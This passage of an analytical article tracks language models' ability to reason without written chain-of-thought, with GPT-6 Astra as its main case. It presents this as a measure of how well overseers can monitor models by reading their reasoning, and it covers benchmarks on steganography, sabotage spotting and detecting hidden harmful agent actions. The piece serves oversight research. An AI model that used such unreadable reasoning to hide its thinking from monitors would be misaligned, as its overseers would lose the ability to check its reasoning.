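The two models have the same 50% horizon, but the first is 80% reliable on one-minute tasks and the second only on 15-second tasks. METR's agents, which can reason in writing and use tools, have 80% horizons a quarter to a sixth as long as their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *k* between about 0.8 and 1. The curves for immediate answers may be flatter, since *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports fits for Astra with a *k* between about 0.26 and 0.55.

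When the curve is flat, small errors in measured accuracy cause large errors in the horizon. Suppose the model's success rate on four-minute tasks rises from 50% to 60%. Its horizon rises from 4 minutes to 6 if *k* is 1, but to 9 if *k* is 0.5.

The human times are also uncertain, because they depend on who is timed and how failed attempts are treated. When METR tested people on its own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Kwa and colleagues averaged only the times of people who succeeded, but METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adjusts the length of a task for the share of people who fail it, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that many people fail.

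Some of this uncertainty doesn't affect the trend. If every time estimate is three times too long, every model's horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance", because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and complete others easily that people find hard. It still uses them for computer-security tasks because it can draw trends from them.

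### Fourteen models and two scales

In June 2026, Ward and colleagues published time horizons for immediate answers. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on benchmarks of mathematics, programming, knowledge, tool use and safety-related topics such as steganography (hiding a message in innocent-looking text). OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so they used the closest available models instead.

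The main trend uses 32 of the 43 benchmarks, those with short answers. The other benchmarks ask for longer pieces of text or code, or for a series of actions with software tools. A short answer takes only a few forward passes, which leaves little room for written reasoning. These are some of GPT-5.5's scores on the short-answer benchmarks, as *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* lists them:

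| Benchmark | GPT-5.5, immediate answer |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% |
| New problems in the style of GSM8K | 84% |
| A-level exams, multiple choice | 81% |
| Turning an English instruction into a shell command | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 64% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% |
| Sally-Anne problems (what a person wrongly believes) | 59% |
| Greenblatt's competition problems | 39% |
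| Tower of London (a planning puzzle) | 37% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% |
| Sudoku | 25% |
| Crossword clues | 14% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% |

The benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to more than 5,000, but each has the same weight in the fit. Most models answered every question eight times. The researchers corrected the scores for lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%, the usual correction moves 25% to zero and leaves 100% unchanged, so GPT-5.5's 64% on GPQA Diamond becomes 52%.

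Ward and colleagues defined human solving time as the average time a person needs with a calculator, paper and pencil but no language model. For some benchmarks they had records of how long people took, and for others they ran small trials. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, estimated the times after seeing examples of real ones.

They also measured difficulty on a second scale that needs no human times. They gave each question eight times to o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and counted the tokens it wrote before answering. A question's difficulty was the smallest number of reasoning tokens in any successful attempt. An average would include a lot of text that the answer didn't need, because reasoning models often check their work or follow false leads. A model's reasoning token horizon is the difficulty on this scale at which it succeeds half the time, estimated with the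 same kind of curve.

The researchers dropped any question that o3-mini failed in all eight attempts. They say that models without written reasoning rarely solve such questions. If so, leaving them out could make the models look somewhat better on the hardest part of the scale.

A question can rank as hard on one scale and easy on the other. A person might need several minutes to multiply two long numbers on paper, while o3-mini needs a few lines. Questions with low token counts can also be hard for models, as their trouble with chaining recalled facts suggests. One reader of the study said that GPT-5.5 can't reliably count down while replacing every multiple of 7 with a word, even with numbers below 100. A horizon averages over many kinds of question, so it can rise while failures like these remain.

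### A doubling about once a year

| | Human solving time | o3-mini reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 373 days | 437 days |
| 95% interval for the doubling time | 167 to 691 days | 341 to 571 days |
| GPT-5.5's 50% horizon | about 3 minutes | about 1,500 tokens |
| Forecast for 2028 | about 7 minutes | about 3,700 tokens |
| Forecast for 2030 | about 25 minutes | about 12,000 tokens |

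A doubling every 373 days is growth of about 97% a year, but the interval runs from 44% growth to more than a fourfold increase a year. METR's horizon for agents that can reason in writing doubles about twice as fast.

To get these intervals, Ward and colleagues repeated the whole calculation 10,000 times. Each time, they randomly resampled the benchmarks, the questions and the repeated answers, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They also varied the human times by a realistic amount of error. They didn't do this for the token counts, which is partly why the interval on the token scale is narrower.

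The estimate for GPT-5.5 is much less certain than the trend. Its 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 62 minutes, so the upper end is more than 70 times the lower, compared with about four times for the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues explain why the same thing happens with METR's horizons. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for models, so a set that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon together but changes the slope of the trend much less. The estimate of about 3 minutes is therefore a weak basis for deciding what GPT-5.5 can work out in one step, though comparisons between models on the same questions are more reliable.

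The forecasts extend the fitted line. Counting back from 7 minutes at the start of 2028 gives a little over 2 minutes for April 2026, when the data end, so the forecast seems to start slightly below GPT-5.5's figure. According to Ward and colleagues, even a doubling time at the slow end of the interval would give almost 10 minutes by 2030. At the fast end, about eight doublings would bring the horizon to roughly ten hours. The 2030 forecast of 25 minutes is therefore the middle of a very wide range. GPT-6 Astra has probably already passed the figure for 2028.

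The tests need little computing power, and Ward and colleagues suggest that AI companies run them on their own models. An OpenAI team including Pachocki (2026) took up the idea of tracking this ability in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which used no-CoT capability as one of two imperfect indicators of how well people can monitor a model by reading its reasoning. In December, the LessWrong user draganover (2026) called in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* for all the leading developers to publish no-CoT horizons and a measure of how well their models predict text.

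### Too few long tasks

When the researchers presented their results on LessWrong, an online forum, a reader noticed from the curves that Claude Opus 4.7 did well on tasks that take people less than a minute, badly on five-minute tasks and well again on tasks of about an hour. The formula can't describe this pattern, because its predicted success rate only falls as tasks get longer.

Another reader found a likely cause. Among the short-answer benchmarks, nearly everything above half an hour seemed to come from SHADE-Arena, in which a model reads the record of an AI agent's work and judges whether the agent secretly did something harmful. The score is the share of harmful records that the model catches while raising a false alarm on only 1 or 2% of the harmless ones. A small shift in the model's suspicion ratings can make this score jump. GPT-5.5 catches 56% of the harmful records when it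 sees only the agent's actions and 99% when it also sees the agent's reasoning. These two closely related versions count as separate benchmarks.

The human times for this task may also be misleading. A person presumably spends much of the hour reading the record, while a transformer processes all of it in parallel. A model that succeeds on a long record therefore hasn't necessarily done anything like an hour's reasoning in one pass, and the task may be no harder for it than a short puzzle.

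The researchers replied that they had plenty of longer tasks, but mostly in benchmarks outside the main trend. Adding those benchmarks shortens the doubling time slightly, because the newest models do well on long software tasks even when limited to issuing commands. They also noted that varying the human times in the 10,000 repeats sometimes pushes shorter tasks past half an hour.

The first reply rests on weaker tests, as the reader pointed out, because a model can write reasoning in its code. The prompts forbade this, and one even banned planning inside print statements, but some models may have done it anyway. The researchers therefore have good reason to leave those benchmarks out of the main trend, but for the same reason those benchmarks can give the trend only limited support.

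The scarcity of long tasks matters less for older models with horizons of seconds than for GPT-5.5, because the questions a model gets right about half the time have the most influence on its horizon. It matters most for the forecasts, since a set with so few tasks above half an hour can't properly test whether a model has reached 25 minutes. In September the researchers themselves wrote that the suite needs more benchmarks with tasks that take people a long time, and a wider range of task lengths within each benchmark.

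### Solving times estimated by a model

Many of the human times are Claude Opus 4.7's guesses. The doubling time doesn't change if the guesses are all too high or too low by the same factor, but it does if that factor grows or shrinks with the length of the task. Suppose one question takes people ten times as long as another, but Claude estimates that it takes only 6.3 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated times would then rise 80% as fast as the real ones, and a real doubling time of 298 days would appear to be 373 days.

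Kwa and colleagues may have run into this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, where they used the benchmark's existing estimates of how long each problem would take. Horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period. This may be because the people who made the estimates underestimated the time needed for the easier problems in particular, which would widen the range of estimated times and make progress look faster.

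Ward and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the questions with measured human times. The doubling time was 349 days, close to the original 373, so the guessed times don't seem to have produced the trend. But the 95% interval widened to between 166 and 1,883 days, so the measured times alone can't rule out much slower growth. The token scale also supports a doubling time of around a year. It doesn't use human times, although it relies on the same models' answers to many of the same questions.

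### Influential benchmarks and recalled facts

A reader also tried to work out which benchmarks contributed most to the rise in horizon from GPT-4o (roughly 0.9 minutes by the reader's figures) to GPT-5.5 (roughly 3 minutes). A question's influence on the curve is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success, which gives 0.25 when a model succeeds half the time and 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time. Improvements on tasks of about one to three minutes should therefore count most. In one version of this rough calculation, a benchmark about spotting sabotage in AI-written code had more than twice as much influence as any other.

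In response, the researchers recalculated the trend with each benchmark left out one at a time. They agreed that the sabotage benchmark, SHADE-Arena and a few others had a strong effect, but found that removing any one of them didn't materially change the doubling time or its uncertainty. This is good evidence that no single odd benchmark produced the trend. The check is less complete for related benchmarks, such as the two versions of SHADE-Arena, because one stays in when the other is left out.

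Neither this check nor the random redrawing can show what the results would have been with different benchmarks. The reader gave the example of a list in which a third of the benchmarks test whether models remember baseball players' birthdays. A model with a better memory for birthdays would then get a longer horizon, and redrawing from the same list would mostly reproduce that bias.

The benchmarks include some questions that depend on recalling facts. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this but think that enough of the benchmarks require reasoning for the overall figure to track reasoning "well, but imperfectly". Another reader proposed a more cautious description, that models are getting better at answering hard questions correctly when they have to answer directly. This fits the measurements better, because a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it.

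GPT-5.5 does much better on school exams and science questions, where knowledge helps, than on most of the puzzles, where it has to work out most of the answer rather than recall it. A horizon of 3 minutes may therefore be too low for a question that draws on familiar knowledge and too high for an unfamiliar puzzle.

This objection applies less to the growth in time horizons than to their level. Ward and colleagues calculated the trend separately for each subject area and found doubling times from 246 to 387 days. If better recall were behind most of the improvement, areas that need little knowledge should have improved much more slowly, but none did. The comparison doesn't fully separate recall from reasoning, because a single area can contain both kinds of question.

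## GPT-6 Astra and the break from the trend

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, about five months after the last of the data behind the yearly doubling. If that trend had held, the horizon for immediate answers would have grown by about a third in those five months. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Greenblatt asking, around the time of the release, whether Astra was an above-trend jump in reasoning that can't be read. Measurements since then indicate that it was, but the size of the jump is still very uncertain.

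### Scores on 37 benchmarks

Four days after the release, the researchers who had measured the trend tested Astra on 37 benchmarks from their suite, 31 with short answers and six that require longer output. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them. The average gain was 19.5 percentage points and the median was 12. The last column of the table gives the share of GPT-5.5's errors that Astra eliminated, calculated from the rounded scores.

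| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% | nearly all |
| Chains of lookups (n-hop lookup) | 63% | 100% | all |
| Sally-Anne problems | 59% | 99% | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28% | 92% | 89% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% | 69% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 67% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 62% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% | 55% |
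| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 52% |
| A-level exams, multiple choice | 81% | 89% | 42% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% | 12% |
| Crossword clues | 14% | 24% | 12% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 8% |

Counting errors makes it easier to compare gains on tests with different starting scores. Astra gained 8 points on the A-level questions and 12 on KenKen, but it removed more than two-fifths of the remaining errors on the A-level questions and only about an eighth on KenKen.

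The testers report much higher scores on tasks that need steps in sequence, and they count all the puzzles among these tasks. That fits the results for chess, Tower of London and the five tests of abstract reasoning, where the average gain was 50 points. It doesn't fit sudoku well, which surely needs many dependent steps, because Astra still gets more than two-thirds of the problems wrong. Possibly sudoku and KenKen need so many steps that even a much better model rarely reaches the end, so a large improvement would hardly show in the score. Crossword clues differ because a solver who can't think of the word gains little from extra steps.

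Four scores fell, but none of the drops is strong evidence of a real decline. The largest was 13 points, on a test of spotting poisoned training data that has only 36 questions, so the drop is a difference of about five answers. The large gains are far too big to be this kind of noise. Even on ARC-AGI-2, which has only 161 puzzles, the score rose 54 points, and the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

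Users can't set Astra's temperature, so the testers took one answer to each question instead of the eight they took from earlier models. They found its answers hardly varied anyway. Outsiders also can't switch off Astra's reasoning, so they have to rely on the prompt to prevent it. OpenAI has a setting that switches it off, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions no plans to offer it to customers.

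### Greenblatt's problems under another name

The rerun's mathematics set appears as "ryan_math" in one place and "Competition Math" in another, with the same score of 77.1%. It has 897 problems. Greenblatt's first name is Ryan and his set has 907 problems, so this is almost certainly his set with ten problems missing, although *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* doesn't state this. Ten problems could change a score by only about one point.

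If the sets are the same, the accuracy of OpenAI's models when answering immediately rose from 27.0% with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to 39% with GPT-5.5 and 77% with Astra, within nine months. OpenAI had taken almost three years to get from GPT-4's 16.6% to GPT-5.2's score. Astra is about 30 points above the highest score that Greenblatt recorded in 2025, Gemini 3 Pro's 47.1%.

Errors in Greenblatt's answer key now begin to matter. If 2% of the recorded answers are wrong, a score of 77% means that Astra solved about 79% of the problems. If 9% are wrong, which is about the most that Opus 4.5's results allow, it solved about 85%. (These scores are without filler, which raises them further.)

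### A curve with almost nothing to fit

The usual method gives Astra a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours on the short-answer tests. The testers don't believe this figure.

Astra has saturated ten of the benchmarks, scoring 98% or more, and the suite has few long tasks. Many of Astra's failures are on short puzzles such as KenKen, while it does well on some of the longest tasks. Human solving time is therefore a weak predictor of whether Astra will succeed, and the fitted curve is nearly flat, with a steepness (*k* in the horizon formula) of 0.276.

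The testers' main remedy was to add ten benchmarks that don't exist. They imagined tests of 500 questions each, with human solving times from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every question wrong. This brought the horizon down to 18.7 minutes and doubled the steepness to 0.554. Putting both pairs of values into the formula shows what each curve implies:

| Human solving time | Success, real tests only | Success, with ten imagined tests |
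|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 85% | 92% |
| 1 minute | 80% | 84% |
| 4 minutes | 73% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 56% | 34% |
| 8 hours | 42% | 14% |
| 96 hours | 27% | 4% |

If the first curve is right, Astra would solve more than a quarter of the tasks that take a person 96 hours, without written reasoning. Nobody has tested this, but it is very hard to believe, which is a good reason not to take the 2.5-hour figure literally.

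The uncertainty analysis also breaks down. In 664 of the 10,000 random redraws, the results were too even to fit a curve. The rest gave a median horizon of 7.2 hours and a 95% interval starting at 13 minutes with no meaningful upper end. With the imagined tests, the median was 22.8 minutes and the interval ran from 8.2 minutes to an hour.

The two curves are close together for tasks of up to about four minutes. They cross at about 2.4 minutes, where both give Astra a 76% success rate. The 80% horizon, the length of task that Astra completes four times out of five, is therefore almost the same on both. It equals the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/4) to the power 1/*k*. Dividing 2.5 hours by about 152 gives one minute for the first curve, and dividing 18.7 minutes by about 12 gives one and a half minutes for the second. Adding the six benchmarks with longer output raises these figures only slightly,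 to 1.1 and 1.8 minutes.

The 80% horizon is steadier because it falls where the suite has plenty of real questions, so it depends much less on assumptions about tasks of 2 hours or more. It still depends on which real questions the suite contains, and its interval with the imagined tests runs from 29 seconds to 4.5 minutes. The 80% horizon, about a minute, is a better guide to what Astra can do dependably in one step than any of the 50% figures. It can't show the size of the jump, though, because the rerun gives no 80% horizon for GPT-5.5.

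### Are the imagined tests fair?

Because all benchmarks count equally, the ten imagined ones make up almost a quarter of the evidence, and the testers chose ten only to balance the ten saturated ones. They also tried other numbers. These are the results when the shortest imagined test takes people 2 hours:

| Imagined tests | Median 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9.3 minutes to 219 hours |
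| 3 | 39 minutes | 9.4 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 7.7 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 6.8 to 37 minutes |

The assumed solving times matter less than the number of tests. With ten tests, assuming solving times that start at 32 hours instead of 2 raises the median from 21 to 36 minutes. Across all 24 combinations that the testers tried, the lower end of the interval stays between 6 and 11 minutes, while the upper end ranges from 28 minutes to 219 hours.

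A reader on LessWrong objected that the assumption needs separate evidence. The fitted curve can't be that evidence, because adding the zeros changes the curve. The reader argued that Astra might get some questions right on a test of 2-hour tasks, and that a 60% success rate on tasks of 2 to 4 hours wouldn't be surprising given the existing results. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the testers answered that the original curve is uninformative too, and that Astra already does badly on short puzzles, so there are surely long tests on which it would score zero. If the suite had included just three such tests, with tasks of 32, 64 and 128 hours, the median would have been an hour. The testers agreed that their method is "not super principled".

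The reader is right about the upper end of the range, which comes almost entirely from the assumption. The testers' argument shows that Astra would fail a longer KenKen, but one could equally imagine a long test of the kind it is good at. The existing long tasks don't support a figure of several hours either, since most of them come from SHADE-Arena, whose human times are doubtful.

The lower end is more certain. The reader suggested concluding that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that it would be above 8 minutes if it had one. The testers themselves judge it to be between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. When they left out every saturated benchmark as another check, they got 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it excludes the tests on which Astra did best.

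Separate fits for each benchmark show why one number describes Astra so badly. Only 16 of the 37 benchmarks give a usable horizon, and these range from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for SHADE-Arena without the agent's reasoning. An appendix puts the middle of the 16 at about 2 to 3 minutes (the listed values suggest about 4) and recommends comparing that with GPT-5.5's 3 minutes. That comparison would be poor because GPT-5.5's figure covers all its short-answer benchmarks, while the 16 leave out the ones Astra has saturated. The comparison would wrongly suggest that Astra made little or no progress on a suite where it gained nearly 20 points on average.

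### The estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute

AISI tested Astra before its release and measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the system card's section on outside tests of monitorability. This is an 8.6-fold increase, or 3.1 doublings, which OpenAI describes as about an order of magnitude. OpenAI similarly found that Astra can do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models when reasoning is prevented. Some of these tasks require the model to answer immediately with a number, so it can't do its working in the reply or in a tool.

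AISI's figure is close to the rerun's result for mathematics alone, where the best fit is 15.2 minutes and the random redraws have a median of 24.3 minutes and an interval from 17.1 to 41.2. The best fit lies outside its own interval because each redraw adds some error to the human solving times, which weakens the link between time and success and flattens the curve. When a model gets most questions right, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer solving time. The effect reverses when a model gets most questions wrong, and Astra's KenKen horizon drops from 32 seconds to 15.

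Two sets of testers put Astra's mathematics horizon between 15 and 40 minutes without needing imagined tests. Their estimates may not be fully independent, because they could share some problems. OpenAI doesn't say which ones AISI used.

AISI also warns that it had little time for testing and that contamination may have inflated its estimate. Contamination is a serious worry because a model that had seen many of the problems with their answers would show this sort of sudden rise, and most of the problems in Greenblatt's set are old. But leaked answers to contest problems wouldn't explain Astra's sharp improvement on chess, Tower of London and chains of lookups, or its gains on ARC-AGI-1 and causal reasoning, which were larger than its gain on competition mathematics.

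### New questions with longer chains

Questions written after a model was trained are a better check. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol have both answered the same 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions and many newly written. Each model made 540 attempts, at least 20 per prompt, with instructions to give the answer as its first token. Neither used any reasoning tokens. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

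One group of prompts uses the same chain with different starting points. The longest version starts with the city where Albert Einstein was born. The model has to find the longest river through that city, the national capital furthest down that river, the inventor the capital's airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. In shorter versions, the prompt includes the first few results.

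| The question starts from | Hops | Attempts per model | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20 | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 50 | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 4 | 50 | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 3 | 20 | 100% | 30% |

The first two rows differ only in whether the question names Ulm or describes it as Einstein's birthplace. Astra can surely recall where Einstein was born, but having to do so as an extra step cut its accuracy from 62% to 20%. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, even with so few attempts, and looks like a limit on how many recall steps Astra can chain together. The difference between starting from Ulm and starting from the Danube is small enough to be noise.

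In Greenblatt's tests, every model up to Gemini 3 Pro was at or near chance on four-hop questions. He used different questions, and hundreds of them, so his results and these can't be combined into one trend. In this test, however, Sol and Astra were given the same questions, and Sol already struggled with three hops.

Accuracy depends on more than the number of hops. Another question asks for a famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra answered correctly every time, and Sol never did. Astra was still right every time when the question described the Japanese flag and left the model to work out the country, its national drink and the grain. Those links are very familiar, and some may not need a separate step. By contrast, neither model ever decoded a short message in a cipher, even with a worked example.

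People who know the facts could probably answer any of the multi-hop questions in under two minutes. Astra gets some of them wrong most of the time, although it solves about half of the mathematics problems that take people around half an hour. A time horizon measured on mathematics is therefore a very poor guide to how many recalled facts the model can chain together.

In the rerun, Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions that required chains of up to ten lookups. If the test puts the facts in the prompt, as its name suggests, this result is consistent with Opus 4.5 doing much better when Greenblatt gave it tables.

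### How far above the trend

The distance from the trend is easiest to express in doublings. GPT-5.5's horizon was 3.0 minutes. Going from 3.0 to 18.7 minutes is a factor of 6.2, and log₂ 6.2 is about 2.6. At the 373 days per doubling that Ward and colleagues found, 2.6 doublings would have taken 2.7 years, or until about the end of 2028. The other estimates of Astra's horizon give different answers:

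| Astra's 50% horizon | Source of the estimate | Doublings from 3.0 minutes | Years at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | Low end of the testers' range | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 9.2 minutes | Saturated tests left out | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 18.7 minutes | Ten imagined tests added | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 1 hour | High end of the testers' range | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 2.5 hours | Real tests only | 5.6 | 5.8 |

The earlier trend would have produced 0.4 doublings in about five months. The smallest estimate in the table is more than three times that.

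Astra's whole range falls within GPT-5.5's interval of 0.84 to 62 minutes. But the two models took nearly identical tests, so the gap between them is better established than either model's estimate. The improvement is also large when the scores are compared directly, without fitting a curve.

A more awkward problem is that Astra's 18.7 minutes depend on imagined tests and GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes don't. GPT-5.5 would presumably also score zero on ten tests of 2 to 96 hours. Adding them to its fit would probably shorten its horizon too, which would make the jump larger than 2.6 doublings. The only comparable figures in the table are the 3.0 minutes and 2.5 hours from the real tests, and nobody trusts the 2.5 hours. AISI's comparison avoids this problem because it uses mathematics for both models. Its 3.1 doublings are probably the best single measure of the jump, although they cover only mathematics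 and the doubts about contamination still apply.

AISI's figures suggest that the improvement arrived with Astra itself. GPT-5.6 Sol came out between GPT-5.5 and Astra, but its 3.6 minutes on mathematics and poor results on the multi-hop prompts are much closer to the earlier models' results than to Astra's. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model also solves problems in fewer written steps than Sol.

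One model is not enough to tell whether progress has sped up or jumped once. If it jumped once and the old pace resumed from 18.7 minutes, the horizon would be a little under 40 minutes in September 2027. One reader of the rerun worried that the horizon could reach a couple of hours by then, which would take another jump of about the same size within a year.

Scores for newer models would help to decide between these possibilities, but there are hardly any, so the evidence for a break from the trend still comes only from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol to the system card later in September but didn't give it a no-CoT horizon. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published no-CoT results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested Google's Gemini 4 this way.

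## Whether the gap to written reasoning is closing

Astra's immediate answers improved far more than the earlier trend predicted, but its answers with written reasoning improved too. On the tests run on Astra and earlier models both with and without written reasoning, the score gap has mostly shrunk in percentage points. Measured in time horizons, the gap was probably growing until spring 2026, and then Astra narrowed it.

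### Three measures of the gap

The simplest measure of the gap is the difference in percentage points between a model's scores with and without written reasoning. Greenblatt reports in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of his competition problems when answering immediately and 90.6% with 12,000 tokens of reasoning, a difference of 45.4 points.

Opus 4.5 failed on 54.8% of the problems without reasoning and 9.4% with it, so the ratio of its error rates was 5.8.

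The third measure is the ratio of the model's 50% time horizon with reasoning to its 50% horizon without it. It has no upper limit as long as testers have enough long tasks.

These measures can disagree even about the same models. Imagine a test on which every question takes people 8 minutes, and a series of models whose horizons are always 16 times as long with reasoning as without. With *k* = 1, the horizon formula gives these scores:

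| Horizon, immediate | Horizon, reasoning | Score, immediate | Score, reasoning | Difference | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 8 minutes | 6% | 50% | 44 points | 1.9 |
| 2 minutes | 32 minutes | 20% | 80% | 60 points | 4.0 |
| 8 minutes | 2.1 hours | 50% | 94% | 44 points | 8.5 |
| 32 minutes | 8.5 hours | 80% | 98% | 18 points | 13.0 |

The difference grows and then shrinks, but it shrinks in the last rows only because the models that reason are already close to the maximum score. The error ratio keeps rising towards 16, even though reasoning helps every model by the same factor in time.

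The gap has nearly closed on grade-school word problems. In 2022, written steps added 39 points to the largest PaLM's score on GSM8K. Astra solves 97% of newer problems in the same style without written reasoning, so reasoning can add at most 3 points.

### Scores with and without reasoning

The next table shows immediate scores and scores with reasoning for models from late 2025 and 2026. The immediate scores of GPT-5.5 and Astra come from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. OpenAI published Astra's scores with reasoning, which are its best results at any level of effort. GPT-5.5's scores with reasoning come from TAAFT's *GPQA Diamond* and *ARC-AGI-2*, two pages on a website that collects benchmark results.

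| Model | Test | Immediate | With reasoning | Difference | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Competition problems | 45.2% | 90.6% | 45 points | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond | 64% | 93.6% | 30 points | 5.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPQA Diamond | 89.4% | 96.0% | 7 points | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 85.0% | 84 points | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-2 | 55% | 95.0% | 40 points | 9.0 |
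| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-1 | 92% | 98.5% | 7 points | 5.3 |

From GPT-5.5 to Astra, the difference between scores with and without written reasoning fell by more than three-quarters on GPQA Diamond and by about half on ARC-AGI-2. The error ratio also fell on GPQA Diamond but rose on ARC-AGI-2, where Astra made about 55% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 when answering immediately and two-thirds fewer when reasoning.

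The horizon formula offers a way to settle the disagreement. In it, a model's odds of success (its successes divided by its failures) depend on how its horizon compares with the length of the task. If *k* stays the same, the factor by which reasoning multiplies those odds can fall only if the ratio of the model's horizons with and without reasoning falls. On ARC-AGI-2, reasoning multiplied GPT-5.5's odds by several hundred (the exact figure depends on how its 1% was rounded) and Astra's by about 16. On GPQA Diamond, the factor fell from about 8 for GPT-5.5 to 3 for Astra. By this measure, Astra narrowed the gap on both tests.

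The gap almost certainly narrowed on ARC-AGI-1 too, although there is no score for GPT-5.5 with reasoning on that test. GPT-5.5 solved only 28% of the puzzles without reasoning. Its error ratio would have been as low as Astra's 5.3 only if it had scored below about 87% with reasoning. That is very unlikely, because it scored 85% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

Astra scores 77% on the competition problems when it answers immediately, so written reasoning can add at most 23 points, about half of what it added for Opus 4.5.

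The error ratios are the least reliable figures in the table. Astra's 4% error rate on GPQA Diamond amounts to about eight questions, so a few mistakes in the answer key could change the ratio a lot. Similarly, if 4% of the recorded answers to the competition problems are wrong, Opus 4.5's true error ratio is about 9.4 instead of 5.8, while the difference between its two scores only grows from 45 to 47 points. The two scores in most rows also come from different testers, who may not have used exactly the same questions.

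Correcting for lucky guesses on GPQA Diamond multiplies the error rates with and without written reasoning by four-thirds. This leaves the ratio between them unchanged but increases the difference for GPT-5.5 from 30 points to 39.

A model's score with its reasoning setting turned off can't be used as a measure of how well it answers without written reasoning. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC puzzles, tested Astra on unfamiliar turn-based games. With software that let the model carry notes from turn to turn, Astra scored 35.2% with its reasoning effort set to "none" and 62.7% at the maximum setting. With software that preserved its hidden reasoning state between requests, it scored 96.7% at "none" and 99.9% at "high".

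Neither pair measures the gap, because Astra could write notes or other text between moves even at "none". In the first set-up it scored 17.5% at "low" effort, which was worse than at "none", possibly because at "none" it had no separate place to reason and put more of its working into the visible notes.

### A ratio that doubled about once a year

Scores on fixed tests are a poor guide to the long-run trend because most models have been tested only one way and the tests saturate. Time horizons cover a longer period. Ward and colleagues estimate that the time horizon for immediate answers doubles every 373 days, which they compare with the 182 days that Kwa and colleagues reported for agents that can reason in writing on METR's software tasks.

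If both trends hold, the ratio of the two horizons after *t* days is

*R*(*t*) = *R*(0) × 2^(*t*/182 − *t*/373)

The horizon with reasoning doubles every 182 days and the immediate horizon every 373 days, so the ratio between them doubles about every 355 days (1/182 − 1/373 ≈ 1/355). At these rates, the ratio would grow about fourfold over two years.

The uncertainty is large. At the slow end of the 95% interval for immediate answers (doubling every 691 days), the ratio would double every 247 days. At the fast end (doubling every 167 days), immediate answers would improve slightly faster than METR's agents, and the ratio would take more than five years to halve. The data up to April 2026 make a widening gap likely but don't quite rule out a constant one.

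More recent estimates of METR's trend make the widening look faster:

| Trend with reasoning | Horizon doubles every | Ratio doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original tasks, 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | about 16 months |
| The figure that Ward and colleagues use | 182 days | 355 days |
| METR's revised tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 202 days |
| METR's November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | about 5 months |

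The first and third rows come from METR's January 2026 revision of its task set (METR, 2026). The last comes from a news article about the November update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The bottom two rows compare a recent trend with the 373-day trend, which starts in 2019. This comparison is valid only if immediate answers kept improving at the same pace after 2023.

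### Why growth rates compare better than levels

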